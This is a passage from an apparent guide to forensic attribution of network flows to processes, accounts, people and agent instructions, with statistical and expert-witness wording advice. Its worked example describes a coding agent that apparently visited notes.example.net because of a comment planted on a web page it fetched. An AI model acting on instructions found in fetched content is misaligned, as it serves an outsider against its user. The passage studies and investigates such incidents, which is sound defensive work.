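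If the team instead measured each rate over all the flows, regardless of the other links, it could not simply multiply them. It could conclude only that every link is right for between 1 − (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 66% and 80% of flows. The true figure is near 80% if the errors all occur on the same flows, as they might with proxied flows, and near 66% if each link fails on different flows.

A flow traced to the wrong process can still lead to the right account, and usually will on a laptop with one user. The simplest method is to count the test flows for which every link was right, which requires no assumption about how the errors are related.

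### Why published rates cannot be multiplied

Published rates can't replace a test of the attribution itself. Haas and colleagues attributed 96% of TCP connections, and Anderson and McGrew identified individual programs with an F₁ score of 0.965. The product, about 0.93, isn't a meaningful probability, because the 96% includes every connection with a candidate, whether or not the candidate was correct, and an F₁ score isn't a simple success rate. The first study also used only Linux machines, while the second drew almost no data from Linux. Even studies that use the same dataset may filter it differently, as Huang and Yang point out, which makes their scores impossible to compare.

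SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results*, guidance from a working group of digital forensics practitioners, warns more generally that statistical error rates can be inappropriate or misleading for digital evidence. NIST (2022) says that for some techniques the rates may vary significantly with the technology and how people use it, and that testing every combination of tool and source is not feasible. The 64.9% in the invented table describes almost no individual flow, because the system was nearly always right about direct flows and always wrong about proxied ones.

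This objection also applies to the team's own test, which is a good reason to report each case separately and to repeat the test after updates to the agent, the collector or the sandbox. Testing is still necessary, since only a test with known answers would have exposed the problem with the proxy. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) adds that rates from performance studies are not a thorough assessment of the evidence in a specific case, so an investigator still has to look at the records for the flow in question.

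### How far to trust the host

An intruder with full control of the laptop can suppress or falsify its records, but the network sensor is a separate machine and can reveal flows the laptop didn't report. The team can take every flow Zeek logged from the laptop, remove those that a record on the laptop explains, and examine the rest.

Most flows that still have no host record will have an innocent cause, such as a late record, a reused address, a virtual machine or events dropped under load. The team therefore needs to know how many are normal. Suppose 3% of a healthy laptop's flows have no host record. On a day with 2,000 flows, the team should expect about 60 unexplained ones, and usually between 45 and 75 if they occur independently. A count of 300 would mean something is wrong, though a broken collector is a more likely cause than an intruder. Five extra flows to one unfamiliar server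 would not stand out in the total, so the team should also list unexplained flows by destination.

The network record is much less useful for detecting a false process name. A host record that has the correct five-tuple but names the browser instead of the agent still matches every field Zeek records, though a TLS fingerprint that doesn't fit the browser might raise suspicion. The sensor also can't check the laptop's activity on other networks.

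Comparing several records on the host can help a little. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's program log but not in the session transcript can suggest that someone altered the transcript. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because both files are on the same machine. Records that the host sent to a central store before an intruder took control are more trustworthy than anything still on its disk.

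### Keeping the evidence

Some of the evidence doesn't last. OpenClaw keeps each entry in its list of sub-agent runs for 60 minutes by default, but some settings delete the entry as soon as the run finishes. It never saves the complete text it assembles for the model, and the files that went into that text may change before anyone examines them. An investigator should therefore copy the agent's files before analysing them.

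The team should keep the original records with the collector's version and settings, the matching rule, any clock correction and any known event loss. It should also list the flows it excluded and why. A missing record can prevent later checks, as Huang and Yang found when they examined a public dataset whose labels came from server names. They could reliably recover the part of the connection that contains the name for only 4.98% of the released flows, so nobody could check the other labels from the packets alone.

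Comparing each file with a cryptographic hash stored on another machine will reveal later changes, but it can't show whether the record was true when the laptop made it.

### Wording a finding

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, tells experts to state which level of question they are answering: the source of a trace, the activity that produced it or the criminal offence. "Process 7240 opened this flow" is about source, while "the developer visited this site" is about activity and needs more evidence. The guidance adds that it may help to name the levels an expert has not addressed.

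The guidance also distinguishes "I found none" from "none was present". A team can report that it found no other process with a matching socket record, but this doesn't establish that no other process used the socket. The guidance advises against the phrase "consistent with" when only one explanation is available, because the same findings may be consistent with others.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for US intelligence analysts, assigns percentage ranges to probability terms. "Likely" means 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts must state their confidence in a separate sentence, because confidence can reflect the quality of the evidence rather than the chance of the event. A team might think an explanation very likely but have only moderate confidence because all the records came from one laptop.

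The two guides differ on which likelihood to report. ODNI wants analysts to say how likely an event is. The Regulator wants experts to compare how probable the observations would be under two competing explanations, and to let the court judge how likely each explanation is. A security team deciding whether to block a site needs ODNI's kind of estimate. If the finding may go to a court or a disciplinary hearing, the Regulator's approach is safer, because the people deciding will have other evidence to weigh.

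In the invented notes.example.net example, the model chose the site in 18 of 20 replays with the comment and 1 of 20 without it. The visit is therefore 18 times as probable if the comment influenced the model as if it didn't. Multiplying this number, called a *likelihood ratio*, by the odds based on other evidence gives the odds that the comment was responsible. If the other evidence put the odds at ten to one against, the result would be 1.8 to 1 in favor, or a probability of about 64%.

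Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that a likelihood ratio needs its own statement of uncertainty. The uncertainty is large here because the exact confidence intervals for the two rates are 68–99% and 0.1–25%, and combining their extremes gives ratios from about 3 to almost 800. The team should report the counts as well as the ratio.

Two records from the same source should not count as separate pieces of evidence, and the Regulator also warns against counting them twice. If one collector produced both the socket record and the process record, a fault in that collector could affect both.

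A finding can follow this pattern:

```text
LINK:        [flow] to [process / account / person / instruction]
EVIDENCE:    [records, and the machine each one came from]
CANDIDATES:  [every explanation that the evidence leaves open]
GAPS:        [missing records, known event loss, untested conditions]
UNADDRESSED: [links and questions outside the finding]
```

### One complete case

Suppose an alert leads the team to the 10:14:31 visit to notes.example.net. Zeek logged a flow from port 50231 on the laptop, and the team gathers the following evidence:

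| Link | Evidence | Remaining candidates | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow to process | A kernel probe recorded the same five-tuple for process 7240, the agent | None found | A process that inherited the socket might have no record |
| Process to account | The process record gives `dev` as both account and login identifier | None found | The record comes from the laptop |
| Account to person | The developer logged in at 08:55 and remembers typing the 10:14 prompt | Someone else at the unlocked laptop, if the developer is mistaken | No independent record of who was at the keyboard |
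| Process to instruction | The address is absent from the prompt but appears in a comment on the page fetched at 10:14:07; the replay gave 18 of 20 and 1 of 20 | The comment, or the model's own search for migration notes | The replay may not have reproduced everything the model read |

The collector reported no dropped events that morning. In the invented test, the system identified the correct process for 287 of the 290 direct flows it matched to a single process, so the first link, from flow to process, is strong.

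*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* suggests classifying an agent's action as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. This visit doesn't fit these categories well because none of them covers text written by an outsider, so the investigator should name the text in the finding.

The team also has to choose a word for the probability. If the two explanations seemed equally likely before the replay, a ratio of 18 gives about 95% and a ratio of 3 gives 75%. "Very likely" is a reasonable choice between them. The written finding could be:

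> Process 7240, the coding agent, opened the flow from 192.168.4.142, port 50231, to notes.example.net at 10:14:31. It ran under the account `dev`. The team found no other process with a matching socket record. The developer's prompt did not contain the site's address, but a comment on a page the agent had just read did. The comment very likely led the agent to the site. The team has moderate confidence in this judgement because the agent's log came from the laptop under investigation and the replay had only 40 runs. This finding does not cover whether the developer would have approved the visit or whether the comment's author meant harm.

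ODNI also asks analysts to identify what would change their judgement. Finding the same address in an earlier page or a project file would add another possible source of the instruction. Evidence that another process had inherited the agent's socket would mean rechecking the first link and then every later one.
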